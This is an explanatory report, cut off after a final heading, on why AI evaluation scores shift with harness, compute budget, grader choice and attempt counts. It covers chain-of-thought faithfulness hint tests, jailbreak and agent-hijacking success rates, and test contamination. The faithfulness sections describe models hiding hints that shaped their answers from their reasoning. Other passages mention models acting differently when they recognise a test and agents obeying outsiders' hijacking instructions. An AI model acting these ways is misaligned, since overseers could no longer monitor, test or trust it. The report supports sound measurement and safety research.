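Testing software can change a model's score even on a multiple-choice exam. In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, investigated why its leaderboard showed a lower MMLU score for Meta's LLaMA 65B than Meta's own paper did. MMLU is an exam that covers 57 subjects. LLaMA scored about 64% with the exam's original code and with HELM, a package from Stanford University, but about 49% with a package from the research group EleutherAI. The original code compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the letters A to D, HELM checked whether the right letter was the model's most probable next word, and EleutherAI's package compared the probabilities of the full answers. Only EleutherAI's package ranked another model, Falcon 40B, above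 LLaMA.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of models, goes through the stages of a modern evaluation in *Why benchmarking is hard*. Its main example is GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. Four widely used packages word the instructions differently, and their default temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, ranges from 0 to 1. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. Repeated runs with identical settings varied by about as much, so the test was too small to show whether the settings mattered.

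The harness matters much more when a model has to use tools. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The computers that agents work on can also cause trouble. OpenAI once reported results on only 477 of the 500 problems because it couldn't get the rest to run. Some tests score an answer by searching it for a letter, while others use a second model as the grader. Epoch thinks the choice of grader can have a sizable effect, but gives no figure.

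The API, the interface through which a program sends questions to a model, may also affect scores. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer API, and the Chinese developer MiniMax reported a gain of 23 percentage points from its own API on tau-bench, a test of customer service. Both companies have an interest in showing their models at their best, but the ARC-AGI-3 results make such an effect plausible.

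Many companies host open models on their own servers, and Epoch found that the choice of host was the largest source of variation in access. Some hosts cut answers short or refused requests when traffic was heavy. One host never received the instruction about reasoning effort, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three effort levels. Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which it normally avoids, so the gaps between hosts are larger than a careful tester would publish. Hosts also had more trouble with the recent GLM-4.6 than with the more established Qwen3. Testers usually want to score a model as soon as it appears, when these faults are most common, so the latest point in a trend can be too low.

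### How much computation to allow

A model can often do better if it has more time to work. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much better in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They tested three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with the same harness. Each model made ten separate attempts at every task. The budgets, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), were mostly far above what testers usually allow. The harness used compaction and let a model submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, it also reported whether each answer was right.

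| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software faults) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

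The small gain on TerminalBench reflects a small increase in budget, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. HealthBench is a clearer case of extra tokens bringing little benefit. The FrontierMath average is based on only 12 problems, and results varied widely between models.

These curves give a model credit if any of its answers is right, so they don't measure the chance that its first answer is right. Repeated submission added between 6 and 17 points, depending on the benchmark. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 25 points when the model received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9 when it did not. The 25-point gain is more relevant where users can check answers automatically, such as with software tests, than where nobody can tell the model that it is wrong.

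The gaps between models changed with the budget, though McFadyen and colleagues don't report in the main text whether the rankings did. On FrontierMath the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving, so a small budget would hide part of the newer models' advantage. Splitting the budget between ten shorter attempts, and counting a task as solved if any of them succeeded, raised the average score on all five benchmarks. But the gain tended to be smaller for newer models, and on FrontierMath three of them did worse than with one long attempt. The way testers divide the budget could therefore reverse the order of two models with similar scores.

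AISI has also estimated how the token budget affects the trend in time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. This measure is best known from the testing organisation METR, which changed software partway through its own series. The Decoder reports that the horizon doubled every 67 to 91 days with small budgets. With 50 million tokens it doubled every 40 to 50 days, because newer models gained more from the extra computation. A fixed small budget is consistent over time but gives a slower trend, so McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations at matched budgets across a wide range instead of at a single budget.

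## Chain-of-thought faithfulness: three graders, the same transcripts

A harness or a token budget affects what a model does during a test. The grader scores the finished transcript, but changing graders can still move a model's score by 30 points. This happened in 2026 with a safety-relevant measure, the faithfulness of a model's written reasoning.

Many models now write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or a second program can supervise the model by reading this text, and may spot cheating or deception before it does any harm. A chain of thought is faithful if it includes the things that actually shaped the answer. If it leaves them out, anyone who relies on it will have a false sense of security. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that new training methods or model designs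 could make this kind of supervision impossible, so developers have a reason to keep measuring how well it works.

### The hint test

Testers usually can't tell what shaped an answer, so in the hint test they supply an influence themselves and check whether the model reports it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA Diamond. Each model answered every question first without a hint, then with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. Young kept only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. The faithfulness rate is the share of those cases in which the chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

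Sycophancy hints were claims that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, and consistency hints were claims that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Metadata hints placed the answer in tags that looked like part of the question file. Grader hints gave it as the letter the automatic marking system would mark correct, and "unethical" hints presented it as the result of unauthorized access to the answer key. These five types produced 10,276 switches, in about a third of the runs. Young also tried moving the target answer to position A, but left those cases out of the grader comparison because they had no hint text to acknowledge.

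The test assumes that the hint caused the switch. Some models would have switched without it, in which case there was no influence for their reasoning to mention. One run in each condition is not enough to identify these cases.

### Three rates from one set of transcripts

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three automated graders over the same 10,276 transcripts. The simplest searches for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and accepts any transcript that contains at least one. The second, called the "pipeline", runs the same search and sends the transcripts without a match to a panel of three language models, which decides by majority vote. The third is a single model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which read every transcript.

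The overall faithfulness rate was 74.4% with the pattern search, 82.6% with the pipeline and 69.7% with Sonnet. The 95% intervals for the pipeline (81.9–83.3%) and Sonnet (68.8–70.6%) don't overlap, so random error can't explain the gap between them.

The gap varies greatly with the type of hint:

| Hint | Cases | Pipeline rate | Sonnet rate | Only pipeline accepts | Only Sonnet accepts | Cohen's kappa |
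|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Consistency | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
| Grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |
| Unethical | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |

The table omits the pattern search because Young's figures for it are inconsistent. Its rates by hint type, weighted by the number of cases, average about 82%, but its rates by model average 74.4%, the overall rate Young reports. Both sets describe the same transcripts, so at least one must be wrong. The panel of models added 8 points to the pattern search's rate if 74.4% is correct, but less than 1 point if 82% is. The pipeline and Sonnet figures match their totals.

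Cohen's kappa, in the last column, measures how far two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which they agree. The expected agreement, p_e, is the share on which they would agree if each accepted transcripts at random at its own overall rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

For sycophancy hints, the pipeline and Sonnet both accepted 1,095 transcripts and both rejected 54, so observed agreement (p_o) is 1,149/2,034, or 0.565. The pipeline accepted 97.2% and Sonnet 53.9%, so the agreement expected by chance (p_e) is 0.972 × 0.539 + 0.028 × 0.461, or 0.537. Kappa is (0.565 − 0.537)/(1 − 0.537), or 0.06.

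On sycophancy hints, Sonnet behaves almost exactly like a stricter version of the pipeline. The pipeline accepted all but two of the 1,097 transcripts that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet rejected 883 that the pipeline accepted. Kappa is low because the two graders' overall acceptance rates are so far apart. With those rates, it could not have been higher than 0.064 even if Sonnet had never accepted a transcript that the pipeline rejected.

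Grader hints show the opposite pattern. The two rates are only 2.9 points apart, but the graders disagree on 543 transcripts, or 19%, and most of these disagreements cancel out in the totals. Two graders with similar totals may therefore give different results on another set of models.

### A mention or a reason

Young illustrates the cause with a typical sycophancy case. The model writes that the professor suggested B, then that its own careful analysis also leads to B. The pattern search accepts the transcript because it mentions the professor. Sonnet, which was instructed to accept a transcript only if the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the reasoning depended on it to reach the answer, rejects this one because the text presents B as the model's own conclusion.

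Young's *Lie to Me* reports that the pipeline's panel used the same load-bearing prompt as Sonnet. The pipeline is more lenient mainly because a pattern match settles some cases before the panel sees them. If the panel had read every transcript, the rates might have been much closer.

Metadata hints are the exception, because Sonnet graded them more generously. When a model wrote that an answer best fitted the "expected format", Sonnet counted this as an indirect reference to the hint, but the phrase matched none of the patterns.

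Both criteria are useful. A mention is enough for someone who only wants to be alerted that a professor's opinion was involved, but not for someone who wants to know why the model chose B, because the model had switched to the professor's answer and its "careful analysis" may be an excuse. Young had no human labels to check the graders against, and no grader that only reads the text can establish what happened inside the model.

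The measured rate also depends on which text is graded. With a rougher keyword search, Young found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they know, but brevity may explain part of it, since final answers normally leave out most of the working. If a developer stopped showing the reasoning and testers graded the final answers instead, the published rate could fall sharply without any change in the model.

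### False progress and reversed rankings

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models with the pipeline, at 98.9%, and seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%. Sonnet accepted 96.4% of Qwen's grader-hint cases but only 24.2% of its sycophancy cases, where the pipeline usually accepted a mention of the professor as enough. AI2's OLMo-3.1-32B ranks ninth with the pipeline and third with Sonnet. The bottom two places are the same with both graders but the top place is not, although *Lie to Me* describes the relative rankings as stable. The rank correlation between the two graders is 0.67, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.90 based on only 12 models.

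No single correction would convert the pipeline's scores into Sonnet's. Subtracting the average gap of 12.9 points from the pipeline's scores would put OLMo-3.1-32B at 59.0%, compared with Sonnet's score of 81.0%, and Qwen3.5-27B at 86.0%, compared with Sonnet's 68.3%.

Comparisons within a family of models, which readers might take as evidence of progress, depend on the grader as well:

| Comparison | Change with pipeline (points) | Change with Sonnet (points) |
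|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | +2.8 | +15.1 |
| QwQ-32B to Qwen3.5-27B | +32.4 | +12.0 |
| OLMo-3-7B to OLMo-3.1-32B | −8.3 | +24.1 |

The DeepSeek and Qwen rows compare an older model with a newer one, and Young concludes that newer training improved faithfulness in both families. Both graders rate the newer models as more faithful, but they disagree about how much. The OLMo models differ mainly in size, and the graders disagree about whether faithfulness rises or falls with size.

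Results from separate studies are even harder to compare. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues reported a faithfulness rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's pipeline gives the same model 94.8%. A chart of DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness that used both numbers would show a rise of 55.8 points in about a year.

At least 20 of those points come from the choice of grader, because Sonnet gives 74.8% on the same transcripts. The other 35.8 points have several possible causes that nobody has separated. Young made the hints more explicit than in the 2025 study, for example by putting the grader hint in plain English instead of a snippet of code, and an explicit hint is easier to acknowledge. Young also believes that the 2025 study's grader, which was also based on Sonnet, applied a narrower definition of acknowledgment. The questions differed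 too, and the 2025 study had six categories of hint, while Young's rates cover five. The hosting service may also have updated its copy of the model.

### Which cases to count

Even with the same grader, the hint test scores models on different cases, because it counts only the questions on which a model switched its answer. This gave 1,308 cases for Qwen3.5-27B and 554 for MiniMax-M2.5. The mix of hints can also differ, which can affect the overall score because Sonnet's acceptance rate ranges from 35.5% for consistency hints to 79.4% for unethical ones.

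Suppose two models acknowledge each type of hint at those rates. If half of one model's switches come from consistency hints and half from unethical hints, its faithfulness rate is 57%. If a tenth of the other model's switches come from consistency hints and the rest from unethical hints, its rate is 75%. A developer could therefore raise a model's faithfulness rate by making it ignore consistency hints, even if it became no more likely to acknowledge the hints that still changed its answers.

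Another way to select cases is to count only correct answers. Pan and Pan (2026) examined how this affects a score in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*. They gave models arithmetic problems with several steps, then presented each problem again with one intermediate value changed. A model passed if it reached the new correct answer, which they took as evidence that its answer followed from the steps. ZhipuAI's GLM-5.3 passed on 507 of all 1,000 problems (50.7%) and on 299 of the 515 it had originally solved (58.1%).

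Pan and Pan show that the gap always equals

Δ = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

where A is 1 if the model passes after the change and C is 1 if its original answer was correct. For GLM-5.3 the covariance is 0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515, or 0.038, and dividing by 0.515 gives 7.4 points. Problems that a model solves tend to be the easier ones, on which it also copes better with a changed value. The number of steps accounts for 43% of GLM-5.3's gap, and the rest is unexplained.

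This could also distort a trend. When a model solves every problem, the filter removes nothing and the gap is zero. If a later version of GLM-5.3 reached perfect accuracy but still passed on 50.7% of problems, its score on correct answers would fall from 58.1% to 50.7%, so it would seem to have become less faithful.

The filter can also reverse a ranking, though Pan and Pan show this only with constructed models. One model relies on its written steps 45% of the time and the other 70%, but counting only correct answers changes these figures to 50.4% and 30.8%. Written steps almost never lead to a right answer here unless the model also has a shortcut. The more faithful model rarely has one, so the filter discards most of the cases in which it followed its steps. Pan and Pan detected no such shortcuts in their main runs of real models. Three of the four real models that made mistakes changed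 places in the ranking, but by less than the margin of error.

The hint test selects cases in which the answer switched, whether or not it was correct. Young's hints all pointed to answers marked wrong, so selecting only correct answers would have left almost nothing to grade. Pan and Pan note that selection effects remain even with a fixed grader, and that graders can still disagree when every case is counted.

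### Replacing an automated grader

At the recruitment firm micro1, switching to a new human reviewer hid an improvement. Automated graders also change whenever testers move to a newer model. If a score moves after the grader changes, the new grader may be more accurate, or it may only have different biases. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) call this "evaluator-replacement ambiguity" in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*.

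They tested eight grading models on four sets of answers with reference judgments. Replacing the smallest Qwen3 model with the next size up raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on one set, but no MiniMax release differed in accuracy from the one before it by a statistically reliable amount. The best grader varied from one set to another. More accurate graders tended to be less biased, but all showed some bias. MiniMax-M2.7, for example, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Repeated votes from one model barely helped, because it tended to make the same mistakes each time. Five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%.

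A newer version of a grader can be more lenient than the older one, although testers often assume it will be harsher. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how older and newer versions of three open models scored the same research proposals. Qwen became more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, while Gemma may have become slightly stricter. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific comment on each one, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed.

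The remedy depends on how the scores change. If they all shift but keep the same order, testers can recalibrate. If the order changes, no formula can recover the new scores from the old ones, so testers have to grade the old material again. If the scores bunch together, testers shouldn't use the new grader at all. Zhang and Yang propose making about 200 calls on anchor items before switching graders to find out which case applies.

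The anchors have to resemble the real material. Gemma's shift was 0.30 standard deviations on specially built anchors but only 0.11 on ordinary proposals, where it could have been chance. Mistral's scores did not cluster when it reviewed code.

### Whether to keep one grader

Keeping the same grader removes one source of false trends, but hosted graders may not stay available. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of automated essay marking, reports that upgrades within one model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale, and that one version became inaccessible during the study. Emmons and colleagues offer developers a fixed grading prompt that any capable model can run, which keeps the instructions constant but still allows the grader to change.

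A change of grader is easier to correct for than a change of harness, because testers can run the new grader over all the saved transcripts without needing the old models. Sonnet graded all 10,276 of Young's transcripts for $48.99, about half a cent each.

A more serious problem is that a fixed grader also fixes one definition of faithfulness. A series graded only with the pipeline and one graded only with Sonnet would each be consistent, but they would lead to opposite conclusions about the two OLMo models. Neither series alone would reveal the disagreement. The pipeline is also close to saturation, with five of the 12 models above 94%, so it could barely register further improvement.

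Other parts of the protocol could still change even if the grader stayed fixed. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that models mentioned hints much more often when given larger computing budgets, up to 90% of the time in some settings. They argue that a chain of thought is a compressed account, so one that omits the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. In some models, more than half of the chains that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. A tester who raised the budget but kept the same grader would record an improvement in faithfulness that came from the extra computation.

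Young therefore recommends using at least two graders and publishing the range of their results. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) used two graders on a related test in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They planted a preference, such as a political leaning, either in the user's message or in a document returned by a tool. Their graders, from Anthropic and OpenAI, looked in the chain of thought for a stated decision to tailor the answer to the preference, a stricter standard than a mention of the preference.

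The OpenAI grader gave higher rates for all 15 models and changed some of the rankings, but it reproduced the main finding that models were more open about a preference in the user's message than about one in a document. Here, the comparison between conditions was more robust than the scores themselves, which is encouraging for testers who compare the same models under two conditions. Young's OLMo results show that comparisons between models can be less robust.

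Two graders may also miss the same things, since both see only the text. Researchers can instead measure how much the answer depends on the text, but these measures need checking too. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), a measure based on how much the answer shifts when the chain of thought is removed ranked two models in the wrong order.

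## Attack success rates: when two safety numbers can be compared

Safety testers often try to make an AI system misbehave, a practice called red teaming. They send it harmful requests, usually reworded to get past its refusals, and a grader decides whether it complied. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests that succeed, so a lower rate suggests a safer system. *ACTR* (2026), a paper on safety training in several languages, calls ASR a standard metric and uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the grader.

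People use attack success rates to rank systems and to claim that a new version is safer than the last. NIST, the US standards agency, reported that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek "remain more vulnerable than leading U.S. models" to hijacking, in which an AI agent follows an outsider's instructions. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) argue that comparisons of these rates often fail to support such conclusions.

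### What two rates must have in common

Six Microsoft researchers compare the problem to a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients survive for two years on a new treatment and 40% survive for three years on the old one. Comparing those rates is unfair, however many patients took part.

They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the two rates estimate quantities that can sensibly be compared. The survival figures fail this condition. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate is a good estimate of its own quantity.

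Testers need a threat model to say what an attack success rate estimates. The model has three parts. The success criterion defines which responses count as harmful, as an ideal expert would judge them. The distribution of goals is the population of harmful requests that the test should represent. The conditions specify what the attacker knows and may do. In practice, testers use an imperfect grader in place of the expert and a list of requests in place of the population. The measurement's validity depends on how well the grader's judgments match the expert's and how well the list represents the population.

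Testers also need a rule for combining repeated attempts at the same request. The name "attack success rate" is misleading because the rate is usually the share of requests that succeed, not the share of attempts. If a tester makes 50 attempts at one request and only one works, the request normally counts as a success.

### One attempt or the best of fifty

Suppose a system complies with any harmful request 2% of the time, and attempts are independent. If p is the chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

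1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose a system complies with a request 2% of the time on each independent attempt. A tester who makes 50 attempts per request and counts any compliance as a success will report a rate of 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. If a second system complies 10% of the time and its tester makes only one attempt per request, the reported rate will be 10%. The first system complies one-fifth as often per attempt, but its published rate is more than six times as high.

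| Attempts per request | 2% chance per attempt | 10% chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 10 | 18% | 65% |
| 50 | 64% | 99% |

Chouldechova and colleagues found a comparison that gave one method far more attempts than the other. Huang and colleagues had reported a success rate of 89% for their own method against a version of Meta's Llama 2, and 31% for a rival method. Huang and colleagues drew 392 responses to each request with their own method and graded the most promising one, but drew only one response per request with the rival. If each response independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 responses would be 98%.

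Huang and colleagues had also concluded that some decoding settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words, make the model more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 2 chat models with the same 100 requests and 49 settings, but drew 49 responses to each request under every setting. They could then calculate a single-response rate and a best-of-49 rate for each setting.

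On the larger model, the best-of-49 rate rose with temperature, while the single-response rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, where responses are most random. Most of the apparent vulnerability therefore came from combining random responses with many attempts. The result was less clear on the smaller model because its single-response rate also rose with temperature.

The two rates can diverge because an average hides differences between requests. A single-response rate of 20% could mean that a fifth of requests always succeed and the rest never do, in which case the best-of-49 rate is also 20%. It could also mean that every request has a 20% chance, in which case 49 attempts will succeed on practically all of them. The real change was less extreme. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but more went from almost no chance to a small one,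 which can make success likely over 49 attempts.

A published single-attempt rate can't be converted into a best-of-50 rate without results for each request. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports that the average success rate across five hijacking tasks was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. If every attempt on every task had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate with 25 attempts would be almost exactly 100%, so some tasks must have been much harder than average.

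Giving both systems the same number of attempts makes the comparison coherent, but the ranking may still depend on that number. For example, with one attempt per request, the system that complies with any request 2% of the time looks safer than one that always complies with a tenth of requests and never with the others (2% against 10%). With 50 attempts, it looks less safe (64% against 10%). Both comparisons are correct, and which one matters depends on whether real attackers can easily keep trying.

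In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared two attack methods on one model, and the ranking reversed when they changed the number and arrangement of attempts. The first method's success rate fell from 64% to 16%, while the second's rose from 32% to 66%. The change also altered how the first method searched for a successful prompt, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of attempts.

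Sending the same request many times can succeed without any special method of attack. Chu and colleagues compared 17 attack methods, giving each about 50 attempts per request, but they tried the unmodified requests only once. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent the same unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature and got a success rate of 83%. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most of the others below 60%. The two teams used different graders, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

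Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect at an ordinary temperature. A Llama 2 model complied with none of 50 unmodified requests when they asked each one once. When they asked each one 100 times, their strictest grader counted a success on 50% of the requests, while a search for refusal phrases counted 100%. One author's informal reading of the responses gave about 42%. The study covered only three small models and did not repeat the whole experiment, but its results suggest that a single refusal is weak evidence of safety.

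### Harmless requests in a harmful set

An attack success rate can also mislead if the requests don't match the behaviour that testers want to measure. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to break the usage policies of large AI companies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The researchers reported success rates above 80% for political requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and took this as evidence that the models were doing what OpenAI prohibited.

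Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political requests against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that complying would clearly break the policy in one case and clearly not in two, and that the other seven were borderline. Several requests were only questions about whether the model could do something, so it could answer "yes" without doing it.

Such requests can create a false trend in either direction. The ASR will fall if a developer teaches its next model to refuse questions about dating apps, and rise if the developer corrects needless refusals, although neither change makes the model safer or more dangerous.

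### When a grader makes more mistakes on one system

At the recruitment firm micro1, two reviewers graded the same system with different severity. The opposite can also happen, when one grader treats two systems differently. If α is the true success rate, the rate a tester should expect to report is

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the grader marks as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it marks as successes.

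Suppose a developer halves the true attack success rate from 10% to 5%. The grader catches 90% of successful attacks on both the older and newer systems. It also wrongly counts 8% of failed attacks on the older system as successes, and the table shows two possibilities for this error rate on the newer one.

| | Older system | Newer system, same errors | Newer system, more false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
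| True success rate | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Real successes caught | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Failed attacks wrongly flagged | 8% | 8% | 15% |
| Reported success rate | 16.2% | 12.1% | 18.8% |

If the grader makes the same errors on both systems, the reported rate falls by only a quarter even though the true rate has halved. If it wrongly counts 15% of the newer system's failed attacks as successful, the reported rate rises even though the newer system is safer.

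Two systems with the same true attack success rate can have different reported rates, even if the grader is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems have a true rate of 50% and the grader is right 80% of the time on each, but the reported rates are 46% and 60%. The grader more often counts successful attacks as failures on the first system, and failed attacks as successes on the second.

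A grader can make different errors on a new model because that model writes differently. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of responses could raise a safety grader's rate of missed harmful answers by up to 24 percentage points on the same dataset. Andriushchenko and colleagues (cited by Chouldechova and colleagues) noticed that their graders often mistook one kind of safe answer from Anthropic's Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

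False positives matter more as systems become safer. With the 8% false positive rate in the example, even a perfectly safe system would score 8%, and a fall in the true rate from 1% to 0.1% would lower the reported rate only from 8.8% to 8.1%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in content moderation. If 0.1% of posts break the rules and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half of the flagged posts don't break the rules.

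Grader errors inflate the attack success rate (ASR) even more when an attack counts as successful if any one of many attempts is flagged. If the grader wrongly flags 8% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless responses 98% of the time, so a system that never complied would have a reported ASR of 98%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence that this happens in practice. The study collected human labels for 6,642 responses that one automated grader had flagged as harmful, then tested other graders against those labels. Accuracy varied with the model, the attack and the type of harm, and was often close to chance. Attacks that made many attempts benefited most from false positives. The responses were unusually hard to grade because the sample left out the plain refusals that graders easily recognise, so the graders would be more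 accurate on a full test.

Testers who know a grader's error rates can correct for them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a formula that follows from the one above:

corrected rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the newer system, on which the grader produces more false positives, the formula gives (18.75 − 15)/(90 − 15), or 5%, which is the true rate. But if the testers measured the grader's errors only on the older system, they would calculate (18.75 − 8)/(90 − 8), or 13.1%, and conclude that the success rate had risen from 10%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing error rates between systems, especially with a weak grader. A weak grader's TPR and FPR are close together, so the formula divides by a small number and magnifies any mistake.

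Measuring the error rates for each system takes many human labels. With 400 labelled harmless responses from each system, uncertainty about the false positive rates alone would give the corrected change a standard error of about 2.7 points, more than half of the 5-point improvement the testers are trying to detect.

### Is the same procedure necessary or sufficient?

Chouldechova and colleagues also claim that applying the same procedure to two systems is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison.

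The grader example shows that it isn't sufficient, since the same grader can make different mistakes on two systems. Another reason is contamination, if developers trained only the newer version on the test's requests. Models that recognise a test may also behave differently during it. A grader can also become outdated because slang and threats change, as *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) points out. The paper tested 13 graders and found that most stuck to their built-in idea of what is harmful even when told to apply a different policy.

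An experiment by CAISI shows how much an unchanged set of attacks can understate a model's vulnerability. An updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than its predecessor, and the strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed attacks aimed at the new version and tried them on tasks they had not used during development. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

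The 11% estimates how often attackers who reuse known methods succeed against the new version, and the 81% estimates how often attackers who study it first succeed. The difference doesn't mean that the new version was less safe than the old one. To learn whether the update helped against attackers who study their target, CAISI would have had to put similar effort into attacking the older version.

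Two results can be comparable even if they come from different procedures. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, where testers need different materials in English and French. The results can still be comparable if both tests apply the same definition of toxicity and testers show that the tests are equally accurate, for instance by having bilingual reviewers label a sample from each.

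The threat model must therefore stay the same, even if the procedure changes. A safety test could use new attacks every year and still estimate the same quantity if the success criterion, the population of requests and the attackers' resources did not change. Fixing the resources is difficult because red teams may differ in skill and may learn from earlier rounds. Testers who change the attacks therefore have to show that a different score doesn't simply reflect a better red team.

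### What a safety series has to publish

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, measures how much less often AI systems respond safely under attack. It sends each request to a system in its original form and in an altered one, then subtracts the share of safe responses to the altered requests from the share for the originals. The average gap was 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 of the benchmark and 7.57 in version 1.0, published in October 2026.

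Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) warn in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that the fall is not direct evidence of safer models, because the systems, requests, attacks and grader had all changed. The three smaller systems in the new version had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the old figure. Three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. These three may have recognised the attacks, or failed to understand the altered requests, which would make them appear safe for the wrong reason. The grader may also have misread some of their answers.

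MLCommons could have separated some of these causes by running several of the earlier systems through version 1.0 as anchors. It tests only open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, so it doesn't need developers to keep old versions available. But it relies on a hosting company, and it lost two of the ten systems it had selected when that company changed its service.

The grader's published error rates aren't enough to correct the benchmark's results. The grader missed 16.4% of harmful responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If those rates applied throughout the benchmark, even perfectly safe systems would have a reported unsafe rate of 37.9%. But the reported rates were only 11.08% without attacks and 18.65% with them, and correcting the second figure gives an impossible minus 42%. The error rates probably describe harder material than the benchmark as a whole, since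 MLCommons measured them on 859 responses produced with jailbreak attacks. A usable series would need separate error rates for each system, with and without attacks.

A series that tracks attack success rates over time would also need to publish its success criterion and show how the success rate grows with the number of attempts, instead of giving a single figure. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting this curve and giving unmodified requests as many attempts as the attacks. If the series reports results for both a fixed set of attacks and newly adapted ones, it should include how much effort went into the adaptation.

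Publishing the attacks could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass the test, so Maple and colleagues share the prompts and responses only with authorised auditors. Saving the responses also lets testers regrade them when they replace the grader, as with the faithfulness transcripts. MLCommons withheld each system's results for individual types of harm because it could not yet give margins of error that accounted for the grader's mistakes.

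## SWE-bench and FrontierMath: leaked and faulty test questions

Coding tests usually don't need a person or a language model to grade them, because testers can run the code a model writes and check what it does. These checks apply the same standard to every model, but the standard can be wrong, and a model may have seen the answers beforehand. SWE-bench Verified, the best-known test of AI coding ability, had both problems. OpenAI helped create it in 2024 and abandoned it for a replacement in February 2026, then withdrew its support for the replacement in July.

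### Real software problems with hidden tests

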